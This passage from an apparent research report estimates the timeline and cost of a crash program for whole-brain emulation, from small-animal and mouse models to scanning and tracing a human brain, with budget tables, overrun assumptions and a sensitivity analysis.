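Schons expects a good emulation of a small animal in three to eight years. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, thought an insect emulation was realistic within 20 years. The middle case takes eight years, the slow end of Schons's range, because present models cannot learn and the program would have to train most of its staff. The unfavourable case allows 15 years, which is not especially pessimistic given the 25 years or more that Asterisk counts for the worm. Researchers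 would measure the update rules during the same years, with ample time for ten four-month rounds of experiments.

The middle case would finish mapping, modelling and testing a mouse by the end of 2038, which is within Schons's forecast of the 2030s.

The time the human scan takes depends on the optics, the number of staining rounds and the microscope factory. As before, the factory delivers 300 light-sheet microscopes in its first year and doubles its output every year until the program has enough.

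| Imaging input | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope-years per full-resolution round | 16,000 | 85,000 | 210,000 | design target; then measured speed at two voxel sizes |
| Equivalent full-resolution rounds | 2 | 2 | 5 | assumed |
| Total microscope-years | 32,000 | 170,000 | 1.05 million | calculated |
| Microscopes built | 9,300 | 38,100 | 153,300 | calculated |

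In the middle case, the time for two full-resolution rounds is enough if technicians image the general structure at full resolution and the molecular stains at half that resolution. Each half-resolution round has an eighth of the voxels, so four of them take half as long as one full round. The total is one and a half full rounds, which leaves half a round for blocks that technicians have to image again. In the unfavourable case, every round needs full resolution.

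#### What a crash program can overlap

Zanichelli and colleagues say in their full report that a working mouse emulation is probably what would trigger massive investment in a human one. With ordinary funding, the human program would therefore start raising money only after the mouse emulation worked. A crash program would commit the money beforehand and could run several steps at once.

In the middle case, overlapping stages of the work saves eight years. Three come from mapping and recording mice while other teams are still improving the small-animal models. The other five come from opening the microscope factory before the mouse emulation has passed its tests. Opening it early is the best value in the schedule, because the factory would make only 9,300 machines in its first five years, which would put about $2.3 billion at risk if the design had to change. Keeping those machines idle until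 the mouse emulation passed would delay the scan by less than three months.

The favourable case saves only five years because its small-animal and mouse steps are already short. Its microscopes would also need a new lens design, so the factory could not open in the first year or two.

#### Adding an overrun

The first-of-a-kind science projects described earlier took a median of about 1.35 times as long as planned, which would extend 23 years to 31. The favourable case has no overrun because it assumes everything goes to plan, as it roughly did for Apollo and the genome project. The unfavourable case already includes long delays at every step, so adding an overrun would count them twice.

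Neither outer case is very likely as a whole. If each of the four main steps had a one-in-four chance of going as well as the favourable case assumes, and the steps were independent, the chance of all four going that well would be about 0.4 percent. The real chance is probably higher, because a good structure-to-function model would help with several steps at once. All three cases assume that the program eventually succeeds.

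### A worked budget

| Billions of dollars | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small animals | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | published; upper figure assumed |
| Update-rule experiments | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | published costs; number of experiments assumed |
| Mouse emulation | 1 | 3 | 10 | published; middle figure assumed |
| Microscopes and upkeep | 4 | 18 | 91 | calculated; price of $250,000 assumed |
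| Buildings, chemicals and imaging staff | 2 | 9 | 45 | assumed to be half the line above |
| Storage | 3 | 6 | 15 | measured disk prices; servers assumed |
| Segmentation | 2 | 20 | 60 | published estimates, scaled up |
| Proofreading | 10 | 30 | 100 | published speed; further savings assumed |
| Researchers and computing | 15 | 23 | 48 | assumed, $1 billion a year |
| **Planned cost** | **37** | **110** | **380** | |
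| **After a typical overrun** | **37** | **177** | **380** | measured, from past projects |

The microscope cost includes upkeep of $50,000 a year for each machine. It is a little higher than the earlier estimates for the same amount of imaging because a crash program buys more microscopes and uses them for fewer years.

The proofreading estimate starts from 6 million person-years, which is within the range found earlier for PATHFINDER's projected pace. It assumes that better specialised software cuts this by a further factor of 30, 10 or 3. The middle case needs 600,000 person-years at $50,000 each. The microscopes would produce more than a fifth of all the images in each of the final years, so the program would need about 135,000 proofreaders at its peak, slightly more than the whole workforce of the Manhattan Project.

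For segmentation, the favourable case assumes the software needs only a million operations per voxel. The middle case uses the hundredfold fall in cost at the optimistic end of Payne's forecast. The unfavourable case uses the tenfold fall, which would bring the cost to $190 billion at today's prices, but also assumes chips will be three times cheaper by the time the program needs them.

The $1 billion a year for researchers and computing would pay for about 3,000 people at $330,000 each, which includes their use of AI. The same money also has to cover the computers that run the finished model, so it may be too little in the last few years.

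The middle case adds 60 percent for overruns, the average for aerospace projects. The computing projects in the same records overran by an average of 73 percent, and using that figure instead would raise the total to about $190 billion. With the 60 percent included, scanning and tracing the human brain would cost about $133 billion over 16 years, or $8 billion a year.

Schons's range of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars covers all three totals. The middle case costs more than his optimistic one mainly because it includes much more for tracing. If software does nearly all the proofreading, as Schons expects, the middle case falls by nearly $50 billion, including overruns.

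### Which inputs matter most

The table below changes one input at a time in the middle case, before any overrun. With no inputs changed, the planned total is 23 years and $110 billion.

| Input changed | Range of total |
|---|---|
| Time to emulate a mouse | 20 to 31 years |
| Time to emulate a small animal | 20 to 30 years |
| Time to scan and trace the human brain | 20 to 29 years |
| Time to fit and test the human model | 21 to 27 years |
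| Labour that software saves in proofreading | $90–180 billion |
| Cost of segmentation | $92–150 billion |
| Microscope speed | $90–144 billion |
| Five full-resolution staining rounds instead of two | $144 billion |
| Number of update-rule experiments | $110–119 billion |

The largest uncertainty in the schedule, by far, is how hard it is to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and to learn how it changes. The work on the mouse and the small animals and the fitting of the human model all depend on this. If it proved easy, all three would go quickly and the plan would take 15 years, compared with 42 if it proved hard. Taken separately, the mouse stage changes the total time most, though only by a little.

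The total cost depends most on proofreading. If specialised software got no better than PATHFINDER, proofreading would take all 6 million person-years and cost $300 billion, bringing the planned total to about $380 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that with electron microscopes, manual proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the cost of a connectome project. In the middle case, proofreading is just over a quarter of the cost, so the budget already assumes that proofreading will become much more efficient. With both slow microscopes and extra staining rounds, imaging would cost $136 billion instead of $27 billion.

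The inputs that lengthen the program are therefore mostly different from those that raise its cost. Update-rule experiments make up less than 1 percent of the middle budget, but the rules are among the most likely causes of a long delay. To finish sooner, it would be worth overspending on experiments with neurons, worms, flies and mice, since doubling those budgets would add only $4.5 billion. Doubling the number of microscopes would cost more and shorten the scan by little more than a year.

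### Other finishing lines

A generic emulation that can't learn would be much quicker to build. The program could skip most of the update-rule experiments and wouldn't have to watch its models for months to see whether they remembered anything. Suppose the small-animal and mouse steps took five years each and the human testing took two. The planned time would fall from 23 years to 16, or about 22 with the overrun, which gives a date of 2049. This is close to Schons's estimate of the late 2040s, which may also be for an emulation without learning. The cost would fall only from $177 billion to about $164 billion, because the program would still have to scan and trace an entire brain.

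An individual emulation would take longer and cost more, because it needs a more accurate map that also covers the cerebellum. It seems reasonable to double the proofreading budget and allow three more years to test whether the copy keeps its memories and character. With the same overruns, the middle case becomes about 35 years and $230 billion.

This estimate assumes that the program scans the chosen person without first building a generic human emulation. A more careful program would build the generic one first. The second brain would take less time because the factory and trained staff would already exist, although many of the microscopes would need replacing. Scanning would take about 4.5 years, and tracing and testing another 8.5. Better software might offset the added cost of stricter proofreading, so the second brain would cost perhaps $90 billion before overruns. The whole program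 would then take about 49 years and cost about $320 billion.

The update rules might also need to be adjusted for each person. djbinder points out that common antidepressants change how people process emotions, and that changing one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. Slightly wrong rules might change the copy much as a drug would. To adjust the rules, researchers could grow neurons from the donor's own cells and repeat some of the measurements on them. A million measurements would add only about $100 million to the total.
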